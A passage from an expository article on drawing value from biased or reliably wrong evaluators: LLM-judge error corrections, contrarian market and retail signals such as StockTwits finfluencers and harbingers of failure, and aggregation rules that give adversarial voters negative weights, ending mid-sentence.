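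Myers was building on Calvert's *The value of biased information* (1985), which examines how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. Calvert concluded that, under certain reasonable conditions, it is rational to practice selective exposure, or preferring sources that lean toward what you already believe. This preference usually looks closed-minded. His result doesn't depend on biased advice being cheaper or pleasant to hear.

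Suppose a committee thinks a drug is 70% likely to be effective and can consult one of two reviewers. Each reviewer knows the truth half the time. When they don't know, the enthusiast says the drug works and the skeptic says it doesn't. If the enthusiast says the drug doesn't work, he must know, so the committee can be certain. If the committee follows him, it is wrong only when the drug is ineffective and he doesn't know it, which happens 15% of the time. If the skeptic says the drug doesn't work, the probability that it works falls only to 54%, so the committee should still bet on it. Her advice never changes the decision, so the committee is still wrong 30% of the time. She would have to know the truth about 79% of the time to be as useful as the enthusiast.

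In an experiment with such sources, *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) found that when the two sources were equally reliable, participants more often chose the one that leaned toward what was already likely, which is the better choice in theory. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for a person choosing between biased news sources, because the source that shares their lean is less likely to lead them to a mistake.

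The advisers can also have preferences of their own. In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997), a project's value to a policy maker is her own liking for it plus an amount that only the adviser observes. Suppose her liking is 4 and the other amount is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. Going ahead without advice is then worth 4 on average. Consulting an adviser who likes the project exactly as much as she does raises this to 4.9, and consulting a neutral one raises it to 4.5. An adviser who dislikes the project by more than 2 adds nothing, because he objects so often that she does best to go ahead even when he objects. If she also has to win over a hostile parliament, she may do better with an adviser closer to parliament's view, whose support will be more persuasive.

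Not everyone agrees about which lean to choose. *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information Providers* (2020) finds that someone combining several sources makes the fewest errors with sources biased against the more likely outcome. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of equally reliable sources. In the drug example, both reviewers knew the truth equally often. Suppose instead that both give a wrong report 15% of the time overall, so the skeptic is wrong about only 21% of effective drugs. A single enthusiast is then as useful as a single skeptic. But two independent enthusiasts are both wrong 7.5% of the time, while two independent skeptics are both wrong only 3.2% of the time, so a committee that can hear two reviewers should choose the skeptics.

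### Error rates that don't carry over

The Rogan-Gladen correction lets the true share differ between the labeled items and the new ones, but it assumes that the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a developer measured the lenient judge's specificity as 25% on feedback from older models, but the judge catches only 15% of a newer model's subtler mistakes. If the judge passes 90% of the new feedback, 45% of it is valid, but the developer would still calculate 71%. If the judge caught only 10% of the mistakes, the same pass rate would mean that none of the feedback is valid.

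According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, an advantage of the correction is that it remains unbiased when the labeled and new items come from different distributions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that this holds only if the judge's verdict depends solely on whether an answer is correct, and not, for example, on which model wrote it. He tested this on answers by two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to math and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Two larger models served as judges. The table shows Gemma's true accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, and four estimates of that difference.

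| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Corrected, shared error rates | Corrected, separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

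In biology, Gemma was the better model, but both judges' raw verdicts favored Qwen, and correcting them with one shared pair of error rates made the mistake much worse. Collot and colleagues showed that a judge with the same error rates for both models measures J times the true difference, so a shared correction divides the raw difference by J. Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 on Qwen's biology answers, and dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.382 gives about −33. A shared correction with a positive J enlarges the difference but keeps its sign, so it can never fix a comparison that favors the wrong model.

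Mistral Large's J on Gemma's biology answers was 0.094, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so Fiedler couldn't be sure that the judge did better than chance on them. This is why using separate error rates didn't help much. It brought the estimate to −0.2, but with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8.

The last column uses PPI++, which takes the average of the human labels for a model and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the new and the labeled items. The multiple shrinks toward zero as J does, so a useless judge has little effect on the estimate, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula would divide by a number close to zero. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large. The method also needs human labels for every model in the comparison, which removes much of the reason for using a judge.

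Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and being suspicious if the values differ. They clearly differed in biology. In math, Gemma 4's J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet the shared correction gave Qwen a confident lead when the two models were practically tied. A developer can therefore pass this check and still get the wrong answer when the models are close.

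Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which is at least a warning. If the lenient judge's error rates are right, it must pass between 75% and 96% of a large batch, so a pass rate of 98% means that those error rates are wrong for that batch. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For one film catalog, the specificity was estimated from three labeled items, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When a judge that does better than chance flags nothing, the formula can't return a positive number.

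The correction works much better when the judge is already accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Where the judge found matches in about 20% of pairs, the correction changed the figure by less than a percentage point. Even with this judge, the correction has a larger relative effect when matches are rare, and an observed 6% would become about 3%. The study's conclusions were the same with or without the correction. Even an accurate judge's error rates need to be measured again if its behavior changes after it learns that its errors are being corrected.

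## Contrarian indicators in markets and product launches

A contrarian indicator is an opinion or choice that people treat as a reason to do the opposite. An investor might sell a stock because a famous commentator recommends it, and a store might drop a new product because certain customers keep buying it. This form of inversion is more complicated in markets, where an adviser can turn out to be wrong because people followed the recommendation, since a stock's future price depends partly on how many people have already acted on it.

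### Influencers on StockTwits

The best data come from StockTwits, a social network where users post short messages about stocks. In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) examined 72 million messages that more than 29,000 users posted between July 2013 and January 2017. Bloomberg supplied the messages and scores each one as positive, neutral or negative about a stock.

Kakhbod and colleagues calculated each stock's abnormal return over the 20 trading days (about a month) after a user's message about it. The abnormal return is the part that five broad factors, such as the movement of the whole market and company size, don't explain. They reversed its sign if the message was negative, then averaged the results for each user to get the user's measured alpha. Someone who praises a stock with an abnormal return of −3% and criticizes one with −1% has a measured alpha of −1%,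 the average of −3% and +1%.

The average user had a measured alpha of −0.63% a month. The estimates for individual users were very unreliable, with an average standard error of 3.9 percentage points. But 19.8% of users had an alpha significantly different from zero at the 5% level, compared with the roughly 5% expected from luck alone.

To separate skill from luck, Kakhbod and colleagues treat each user's measured alpha as a true alpha plus a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation equal to that user's standard error. They then estimate the mix of true alphas that, with these errors added, best fits the measured ones. The mix contains some users with a true alpha of exactly zero, two groups above zero and two groups below. Within each of these four groups, alphas near zero are more common than those far from it.

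"Finfluencers" estimates that 28% of StockTwits users are skilled, 16% are unskilled and 56% are "antiskilled", meaning their true alpha is negative. Following the skilled users would earn an abnormal return of 2.6% a month, and following the antiskilled users would earn −2.3%. The antiskilled figure is an average of two very different groups. About 46% of all users have a mean alpha of −1.1% a month, while another 11% average −7.5% and account for more than 60% of the total shortfall.

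A revised version that Kakhbod and colleagues released in December 2024 shows how much the split depends on the model's assumptions:

| Groups on each side of zero | Time horizon | Skilled | Unskilled | Antiskilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (main estimate) | 20 days | 29% | 17% | 55% |
| One | 20 days | 15% | 56% | 27% |
| Three | 20 days | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| Two | 5 days | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| Two | 1 day | 18% | 54% | 28% |

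The model with one group on each side fits the data badly, but the model with three on each side fits slightly better than the main one and leaves nobody with zero skill. With data this noisy, it is hard to tell a true alpha of zero from one of −0.2%. The antiskilled majority therefore probably includes many users whose advice is only slightly harmful, and inverting that advice would earn very little.

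The errors also persist only weakly. In the earlier version, from March 2024, the researchers estimated users' skill separately before and after the start of 2016. Their regression implies that users with an estimated alpha of −2.3% in the first period would average about −0.5% in the second, compared with −0.3% for users with an estimate of zero. Someone who looked 90% likely to be antiskilled in the first period would look about 55% likely in the second, compared with 53% for someone who started at 30%. Noise in the second set of estimates hides some real persistence, but the first set would have been little help in choosing individual users to bet against. The December version instead compares the first year with the whole sample, which includes that year, so the two would agree to some extent even if the results were pure luck.

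### Betting against the worst users

In the March version, Kakhbod and colleagues also tested whether betting against these users would have made money. They picked the tenths of users with the lowest and highest estimated alphas before 2016, and followed the stocks each group wrote about during 2016. The table shows the average return over 20 trading days.

| Messages | Unadjusted | Adjusted for the market | Adjusted for five factors |
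|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, from antiskilled users | +2.16% | −0.03% | −1.24% |
| Negative, from antiskilled users | +2.00% | −0.11% | −1.05% |
| Positive, from skilled users | +2.74% | +0.77% | −0.31% |
| Negative, from skilled users | +2.75% | +0.68% | −0.38% |

Shorting a stock means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, which makes a profit if the price falls. Kakhbod and colleagues conclude that a contrarian could have earned about 1.2% a month, which matches the abnormal return from shorting the stocks that antiskilled users praised.

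This is weak support for inversion, though. If the antiskilled users' verdicts were backward, the stocks they criticized should have done well, but those stocks did almost as badly as the ones they praised. Someone who inverted every verdict would have gained 1.24% on the praised stocks and lost 1.05% on the criticized ones. Returns were poor after these users discussed a stock, and differed by only 0.2 points depending on whether they liked it, so these users resemble a judge whose J is close to zero.

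The profit also depends heavily on how returns are adjusted. The praised stocks rose by 2.16%, so a short seller with no other positions would have lost money. After adjusting for the market alone, the abnormal return was almost zero. To earn the 1.2%, a trader would have had to offset the other factors too, by holding stocks with similar characteristics. The 1.2% is before trading costs, and antiskilled users tend to praise stocks that are hard to sell short.

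The December 2024 version leaves out the contrarian portfolio. It adds a model in which influencers attract followers by being active and engaging, so a bad record doesn't drive them out. The abstract of the 2025 version by Kakhbod and colleagues gives no contrarian return or percentages, but reports that unskilled and antiskilled users post overly optimistic messages that precede price reversals. In July 2026, the Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* still used the classification, putting the skilled share at 28% and the antiskilled users' return at −2.3% a month. But the evidence that anyone could profit from betting against antiskilled users comes from the March 2024 version.

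### Where the profit comes from

Yudkowsky argued that a reliably wrong adviser needs some source of information about the truth. The thousands of StockTwits users who are reliably wrong seem more likely to be recommending stocks whose prices are already too high than to have hidden knowledge about companies and get it backward. The March version found that antiskilled users favor stocks that have recently risen and that other users already like. When antiskilled users post more positive messages about a stock, small investors buy more of it the next day, relative to how much they sell. Skilled users' messages have no significant effect of this kind.

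Suppose a stock is worth $100, enthusiasm lifts it to $103, and it drifts back to $100 over the next month. An adviser who recommended it at $103 looks antiskilled, and a trader who sold it short at that price makes $3 a share. The adviser didn't need to know anything about the company, and the trader's profit comes from the people who bought at $103.

It is less clear whether the messages cause the rise. Followers might push the price up, or the influencers and small investors might both be chasing a rise that began without them. The study measures returns from the close of the day on which a message appears, so it misses any jump earlier that day. The cause matters to a contrarian, because if followers create the overshoot, an equally foolish adviser with no audience offers nothing to bet against. (Some market gurus create it deliberately and trade against their own followers.)

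The rule may not carry over to other platforms either. Kakhbod and colleagues cite Chukwuma Dim's study of Seeking Alpha, an investment site with more curated contributors, where about 56% of authors predicted returns correctly. A trader who reversed the advice there would usually be betting against skilled authors.

### Jim Cramer and magazine covers

Jim Cramer hosts *Mad Money*, a stock-picking show on CNBC. Fortune (2022) described betting against him as a popular joke among investors on Twitter. In March 2023 Tuttle Capital Management launched the Inverse Cramer Tracker, an exchange-traded fund that bet against his picks, and a sister fund that followed them.

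The sister fund closed first, in September 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it had gained 2.2% while the inverse fund had lost about 4.4%, but Brewster (2023), in *Long Jim Cramer ETF Closes After $1.3M in Inflows*, put the sister fund's gain at 3.7%. InvestmentNews' *Second ETF inspired by Jim Cramer closing* (2024) reported that the inverse fund had also attracted little money, only $2.4 million, and would stop trading on February 13, 2024. It had lost 15% since its launch, according to *Inverse Jim Cramer ETF Shuttered*, while the S&P 500 had gained 25%.

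The loss doesn't show that Cramer picks stocks well, because a fund that mostly sells stocks short will usually lose money when the market rises by 25%, whoever chose the stocks. The fund was also a poor test of his advice, because he makes so many calls that its managers had to decide which ones to bet against and when to close each bet.

Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams tested Jim Cramer's stock picks in *Market Madness?* (2012). Stocks he recommended jumped overnight, then gave back the gain over the next few months. The pattern was strongest among small stocks that are hard to trade, and it seems to come from viewers' trades rather than hidden knowledge. His sell recommendations had only weak effects on prices. To profit from the pattern, a contrarian would have to short the stocks that cost the most to trade.

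An older indicator is the magazine cover. Traders like to say that a company's good run is over once it appears on the front of a business magazine. Arnold, Earl and North (2007), in *Are Cover Stories Effective Contrarian Indicators?*, collected 20 years of headlines from *Business Week*, *Fortune* and *Forbes* and compared the featured companies with an index or similar companies. Positive stories generally marked the end of unusually good performance, and negative stories the end of unusually bad performance. This supports ignoring a cover rather than betting against it, because a contrarian makes no profit when a company returns to ordinary performance. Editors who choose companies after an exceptional run will often feature them just before their performance returns to average.

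### Customers who buy failures

Some customers are contrarian indicators even for product launches, where there is no market price to overshoot. Anderson, Lin and colleagues studied the loyalty-card records of about 128,000 customers of an American convenience-store chain in *Harbingers of Failure* (2015). They counted a new product as a failure if it disappeared from the stores within three years, as 60% did.

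"Harbingers of Failure" groups customers by how often the new products they bought failed. It looks at customers who bought at least two products introduced between November 2003 and July 2004, and sorts them into four groups, from those who saw at most a quarter of these purchases fail to those who saw more than two-thirds fail. It then uses each group's purchases to predict whether 2,935 other products, introduced over the following year, would survive, based on their first 15 weeks of sales. Sales to the two groups with the fewest failures raised a product's predicted chance of survival, and sales to the other two groups, the "harbingers", lowered it.

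With no sales, a product's predicted chance of survival in the model is 39.5%. If the group with the most failures accounts for half of early sales, and the other customers share the rest equally, that chance falls to 0.7% at 100 sales. If the group with the fewest failures accounts for half, it rises to 71.8%. With total sales held at their average, raising the harbingers' share from 25% to 50% lowers the chance of success by about 31%, or by 56% if the harbingers are people who bought the earlier failures at least three times each.

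The harbingers presumably like what they buy, so their purchases aren't mistakes. They seem to have unusual tastes, and Anderson and colleagues could identify them about equally well from their purchases of established niche products. A store is wrong to treat every sale as a sign that the wider public will like the product. It also shouldn't simply reverse the harbingers' choices, because a product that sells well to everyone will sell to them too. Their purchases are a warning sign when other customers aren't buying the product.

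The result held when Anderson and colleagues measured market share instead of survival, when they used only five weeks of sales, and when they sorted customers by one set of product categories and made predictions for another. It was weaker, but in the same direction, for customers from a different region. Simester, Tucker and Yang later extended it to whole neighborhoods in *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure*. According to WARC, a marketing information company, they found zip codes where purchases of a new product signal that it will fail, holding purchases by other customers fixed. Simester and Tucker also worked on the first study, so the second is not an independent replication. The original records are also more than twenty years old.

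### Why the signals weaken

Contrarian signals usually look best in the data used to find them. When Kakhbod and colleagues picked the worst users and measured their results on the same messages, the stocks these users praised had an abnormal return of −4.6% over 20 days. That figure partly reflects the users' bad luck. For users picked in advance, the abnormal return was −1.24%, almost three-quarters smaller.

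A real signal can also take decades to confirm. Suppose betting against a commentator earns on average 5 percentage points a year more than a suitable benchmark, and the difference varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 15 points. After T years, the average difference has a standard error of 15/√T points, so it takes 36 years for the 5 points to reach two standard errors, while the inverse Cramer fund lasted eleven months.

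Using a signal also changes prices. If contrarians sell the $100 stock short as soon as the enthusiasts praise it, the price might peak at $101 instead of $103, and the most anyone can make is $1 a share. If trading and borrowing the shares cost that much, nobody has a reason to continue. Followers also overpay by less, so the adviser's record improves, and the old record exaggerates how wrong the adviser now is.

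McLean and Pontiff (2016) measured this decay for 97 published predictors of stock returns in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* The predictors earned 26% less after the original studies' data ended, and 58% less after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of choosing predictors after the fact, and attribute the further drop to investors who learned from the research.

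The harbingers' signal may last longer, since a store's use of it doesn't move prices and most customers will never know about it. But the store will find it harder to check whether the signal still works. If it drops whatever harbingers buy, those products will fail because the store dropped them, and its records will seem to confirm the rule even if the harbingers' tastes have changed. To find out, the store would have to keep selling some products it expects to fail. Anderson and colleagues estimate that stocking a failure for a year costs the store about half the annual profit of an average product in the same category.

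## How aggregation algorithms turn wrong votes into negative weights

An aggregator is any rule or algorithm that combines several evaluators' verdicts into one. If it weights evaluators to make the combined verdict as accurate as possible, it automatically gives a consistently wrong evaluator a negative weight, which inverts that evaluator's verdicts. No one has to decide to invert them, the way a store manager decides to treat harbingers' purchases as a warning.

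### The optimal weighted vote

Suppose several evaluators vote on a yes-or-no question. The two answers are equally likely beforehand, evaluator i is right with probability pᵢ, and the evaluators' errors are independent. If the answer is "true", everyone who voted "true" is right and everyone else is wrong. If the answer is "false", it is the other way round. To compare the two cases, we multiply the probabilities of all the votes in each case and divide one product by the other. Each "true" vote contributes a factor of pᵢ/(1−pᵢ) to this ratio, and each "false" vote contributes (1−pᵢ)/pᵢ. The logarithm of the ratio is the weighted sum introduced earlier,

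S = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)),

where xᵢ is the vote, +1 or −1. If S is positive, "true" is the better guess. No other rule can be right more often, because this one picks the likelier answer for every possible set of votes. Nitzan and Paroush published the result in 1982. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof, and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) still relies on the same weights.

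The derivation also holds when pᵢ is below one half, so inversion needs no separate rule. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) considers five people who are right 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time. With one vote each, the majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. With log-odds weights, the best two decide when they agree, the majority of the other three decides when they don't, and the group is right 92.7% of the time. If evaluator B, who is wrong 90% of the time, replaces one of the best two, the accuracy of the unweighted majority drops to 63.5%. The weighted vote stays at 92.7%, because B's weight of −2.2 reverses B's votes, which are then right as often as those of the person B replaced. Ignoring B would give 90%.

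These weights can be far too extreme when track records are short. An evaluator that gets five out of five known-answer items wrong has an estimated accuracy of zero and a weight of minus infinity, so its next vote, reversed, would overrule everyone else's. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyze a less extreme weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which can't go below −0.5. Another remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record, which gives this evaluator an estimated accuracy of one in seven and a weight of −1.8.

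An evaluator that leans toward one verdict needs a different formula. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) derives the optimal vote from each evaluator's sensitivity ψ and specificity η. The coefficient on a vote is ln[ψη/((1−ψ)(1−η))], which is negative exactly when ψ + η is less than 1, that is, when Youden's J is negative. The lenient judge's J is positive, so the formula never inverts its votes.

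Many weighted voting methods can't assign negative weights. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes the common version, which uses only non-negative weights. In *Confident in the Crowd*, Burke and Klein (2021) test one such rule, which weights each worker by how often they have agreed with the consensus. Under this rule, a saboteur who is right 15% of the time gets a weight of about +0.15, while the log-odds weight would be −1.7. In their simulations, the rule raised accuracy to 78%, from 71% for a plain majority vote. Methods based on Bayes' rule, which can count a saboteur's vote as evidence for the opposite answer, added another 3 to 10 percentage points, though part of that gain probably came from weighting the honest workers better.

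### Estimating accuracy from agreement

All of these weights depend on the evaluators' accuracies, which have to be estimated. Without items whose answers are known, the only evidence is how often the evaluators agree with one another, but that is very informative.

If an evaluator is right with probability p, their skill can be written as t = 2p − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for a guesser and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂) = (1 + t₁t₂)/2. The probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree is therefore t₁t₂. If the two possible answers are equally likely to be correct, this is also the correlation between their votes.

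Suppose three evaluators have skills of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.8, so they are right 80%, 80% and 10% of the time. We don't know this, but over thousands of questions we see that the first two agree 68% of the time and that each of them agrees with the third 26% of the time. The three correlations are then 0.36, −0.48 and −0.48. To find the size of the first evaluator's skill, we multiply its two correlations and divide by the third, which cancels the other evaluators' skills:

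t₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = (0.36 × −0.48)/(−0.48) = 0.36.

The first and second evaluators' skills therefore each have a size of 0.6. For the third, (−0.48 × −0.48)/0.36 is 0.64, which gives a size of 0.8. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) bases its method on this formula. The formula needs at least three evaluators who aren't guessing, because two evaluators' votes give only the product of their skills.

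Parisi and colleagues show that when the answers aren't equally likely, the covariance of two evaluators' votes is J₁J₂(1−b²), where b is the share of true claims minus the share of false ones. If 90% of the claims are true, 1−b² is 0.36, so every covariance is 36% of what it would be with equally likely answers. We can still rank the evaluators, but we can't tell from pairs of votes alone whether the covariances are small because everyone has little skill or because the answers are lopsided. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) solves this problem by also using the joint statistics of three evaluators at a time.

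An older approach, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979, typically starts with the majority's answers as a first guess at the truth. It estimates each evaluator's error rates from those answers, recounts the votes using those rates, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. Parisi and colleagues warn that this method can settle on a poor solution if the first guess is poor.

### The missing sign

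The negative correlations show that the third evaluator usually disagrees with the first two, but not who is right. Skills of −0.6, −0.6 and 0.8 would give the same three products. With those skills, the first two evaluators would be right 20% of the time and the third 90% of the time. More questions don't help, because each pattern of votes has the same probability under both sets of skills. With the correct weights of 1.4, 1.4 and −2.2, the combined vote is right 92.8% of the time. An aggregator that chose the wrong set of skills would reverse every weight and be right 7.2% of the time, the worst result any weights could give.

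Only outside information, called an anchor, can settle which case is real. The usual anchor is an assumption that the crowd is mostly honest, but this can mean two things. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most evaluators do better than chance, while Bonald and Combes assume that the evaluators' skills add up to more than zero. Both assumptions hold in the example. If the skills were instead 0.3, 0.3 and −0.8, most evaluators would still beat chance, but the skills would add up to −0.2, so the second assumption would lead to the mirror image. Even when the sum is positive, the signs of the skills are hard to find if the sum is small. Bonald and Combes prove that halving the sum roughly quadruples the number of questions that any method might need.

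Known-answer items determine the signs of the weights much faster. In the example, the combined vote is right 92.8% of the time in one case and 7.2% in the other, so each known-answer item it gets right favors the first case by about 13 to 1. Two or three items are usually enough, as long as the evaluators can't recognize them.

Evaluators can also agree without being accurate. Parisi and colleagues consider a cartel whose members vote for a shared target instead of the truth. Their method weights evaluators by their part in the strongest pattern of agreement, so if the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, the method ignores a weak enough cartel. In simulations with 100 evaluators, it was still almost perfect when 20 of them belonged to a cartel. But a group's strength is the sum of its members' squared skills, and the cartel's skills are measured against its own target. The honest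 evaluators in their main simulations had skills between −0.4 and 0.6, and the squared skills of 80 of them would add up to about 7.5. By this formula, eight cartel members who always voted for the target would outweigh them.

### BLADE

Buyers in an online marketplace see how their own purchases turn out, so they have something to check other buyers' ratings against. *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) describes a system called BLADE that uses this. Other buyers act as advisers and rate the sellers they have used. BLADE estimates how likely each adviser is to give each rating to a seller who behaves in a certain way. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer how an unfamiliar seller behaves from an adviser's ratings, without assuming that "satisfied" is good news.

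In Regan and colleagues' example, a buyer has ordered from one seller ten times, and nine orders came on time. An adviser rates the same seller "unsatisfied" nine times and "satisfied" once. The buyer infers that this adviser tends to say "unsatisfied" about punctual sellers. When the adviser rates an unfamiliar seller "satisfied" nine times out of ten, the buyer, using BLADE, concludes that this seller usually delivers late. The inference is the same whether the adviser is lying or cares only about the condition of the goods, which happens to be better when they arrive late.

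A buyer can't learn much about an adviser from one familiar seller. The nine punctual deliveries show how the adviser rates punctual sellers but reveal little about how it rates late ones. In Regan and colleagues' main experiment, the buyer knew 11 sellers, and 20 advisers rated those sellers and 11 unfamiliar ones. Deceptive advisers always reported the opposite of what they had seen. As the share of deceptive advisers rose from zero to 100%, the errors of two rival systems that discount or discard suspicious ratings grew, while BLADE's error stayed flat. BLADE can cope even when every adviser lies because it uses the buyer's own experience to interpret their ratings. When the experiment used erratic advisers instead of deceptive ones, BLADE did no better than its rivals, since random ratings have no consistent pattern to invert.

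BLADE also allows for advisers who change. After each observation, it multiplies the older counts by a factor below one. With a factor of 0.9, an adviser's record never counts for more than about ten observations. Regan and colleagues tested this on sellers whose behavior changed halfway through. The estimates recovered faster after the change but were less stable before it.

### More than two answers

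When a question has several possible answers, inverting a vote for one of them means spreading support over the others. Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013) propose a way to do this in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty*. For a question with K possible answers, their method adds a worker's weight w to the score of the chosen answer and subtracts w/(K−1) from the score of each of the others. A negative w therefore lowers the chosen answer's score and raises all the others equally.

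The algorithm starts with equal weights and picks the highest-scoring answer to each question. It then gives each worker a weight proportional to the number of times the worker agreed with those answers, minus 1/(K−1) times the number of disagreements, where K is the number of options. It repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. For a worker who guesses at random, the two terms cancel on average. With five options, a worker who is always right gets 1 per question and one who is always wrong gets −0.25, which fits the fact that a wrong answer gives little information when there are many options.

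Kurve and colleagues also built a fuller model that estimates each worker's skill and honesty and each question's difficulty. They tested both methods on crowds of 100 simulated workers, then replaced ten of the workers with adversaries who avoid the right answer when they know it. The table shows the average number of errors per 100 questions before and after the replacement, for one crowd on each of three datasets.

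| Dataset | One vote each | Share of ten known-answer items right, as weight | Negative weights allowed | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 23.8 → 45.2 | 11.0 → 13.8 | 10.8 → 10.8 | 9.4 → 5.2 |
| Skin diseases | 22.4 → 30.0 | 8.6 → 8.4 | 7.0 → 23.2 | 7.0 → 4.6 |
| Vowels | 22.5 → 42.4 | 13.8 → 14.4 | 12.8 → 11.4 | 15.6 → 9.6 |

Adversaries made the full model more accurate on all three datasets. This result probably makes the model look better than it is, because the adversaries' answers came from the same formulas that the model assumes, while the other workers' answers didn't. Kurve and colleagues also describe adversaries who answer easy questions correctly to avoid detection, but they didn't test any.

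The skin-disease results show that letting an algorithm reverse votes can do harm. With adversaries present, the method that allows negative weights made almost three times as many errors as the one that doesn't. Giving it the ten known answers barely helped, probably because it treats them the same as the 90 it has guessed. If those guesses are poor, the algorithm can give negative weights to workers whose votes shouldn't be reversed.

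Kurve and colleagues also asked 62 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to identify which of five countries each of 50 photographs showed. With 50 workers per photograph, counting every vote equally produced 13.4 errors, allowing negative weights produced 12.5, and the full model produced 3.4. Nobody planted adversaries in this crowd, so the result is better evidence of the benefit of finding a skilled minority than of the benefit of inverting votes.

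### Training a network with hostile machines

Park and Lee's method for training a neural network on several machines, signSGD with federated defense, uses a similar loop. Each round has four steps:

1. Each machine works out from its own data whether to raise or lower each of the network's parameters, and sends only these directions to a server.
2. The server takes a weighted vote on each parameter and sends back the winning direction.
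3. Every machine moves each parameter by a small fixed amount in that direction.
4. The server counts how often each machine has disagreed with the combined vote, treats that share as the machine's error rate e, and sets its next weight to ln((1−e)/e).

All the weights start at 1. For the first 50 to 500 rounds, depending on the dataset, the server pools each machine's disagreements across all the parameters, which number at least half a million. It then switches to a separate estimate for each parameter.

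Park and Lee claim that attackers don't slow training as long as they are a minority. They first show that after T rounds the remaining gradient, which measures how far training still has to go, is on average at most proportional to 1/((1−2P)√T), where P is the probability that a combined vote is wrong. They then bound P with a formula in which each machine contributes (½−e) ln((1−e)/e), where e is the probability that the machine's vote is wrong. This contribution is the same for e and 1−e, so a machine that always flips its votes contributes as much as it would if it voted honestly.

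Suppose each of 15 machines gets 30% of the directions wrong, six of the machines are attackers, and the server knows every machine's error rate.

| Attack | Weights | Combined vote wrong | Rounds needed for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | 5% | 1 |
| Six always flip | Equal | 36% | 11 |
| Six always flip | Log-odds | 5% | 1 |
| Six flip half the time | Log-odds | 10% | 1.3 |

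In reality, the server has to estimate the error rates, which is why the attackers must be a minority. Park and Lee's proof assumes that each estimated weight is within a certain factor of the true one, and its bound is useful only if every weight has the right sign. The proof therefore assumes the anchor. In practice, the anchor is the first vote, when all the weights are equal. In the example with six constant flippers, that vote would be right about 64% of the time, which is enough for the loop to start identifying the attackers.

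However, the outcome depends on the machines' skills as well as how many are honest. If nine honest machines had skills of 0.1 and six attackers had skills of −0.4, the first vote would be wrong more often than right, and the loop would tend to invert the honest machines' votes. This problem didn't arise in Park and Lee's experiments because every machine had the same number of images of each type.

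Those experiments also included attackers who flip half the time. Accuracy fell gradually as their number grew, but the network still learned when 12 of the 15 machines were attackers, because the random votes roughly canceled and the three honest machines could determine the result. With six attackers who always flipped, the method beat a rival that gives suspected machines a weight of zero. It did worse when the server used unweighted votes in the initial phase, because the attackers then distorted the error estimates. In all of these tests, the same machines were attackers throughout, and their flip rate never changed.

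Later work confirms that the attack is serious but doesn't test this defense. *FedSV* (2025), which proposes a different defense for the same kind of training, reports that flipping signs was the most damaging of the three attacks it tried. It compares its defense with established ones that limit the influence of unusual machines but don't invert their contributions.

### Negative weights from correlated errors

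Shapley and Grofman point out that when errors are independent, an evaluator's optimal weight depends only on its own accuracy. When errors are correlated, the weight also depends on the other evaluators, so a negative weight no longer means that the evaluator is wrong.

Suppose two forecasters predict tomorrow's temperature. Neither is biased, but their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2 degrees and a correlation of 0.8. We want weights that add up to one and make the combined error as small as possible. The first forecaster's weight is

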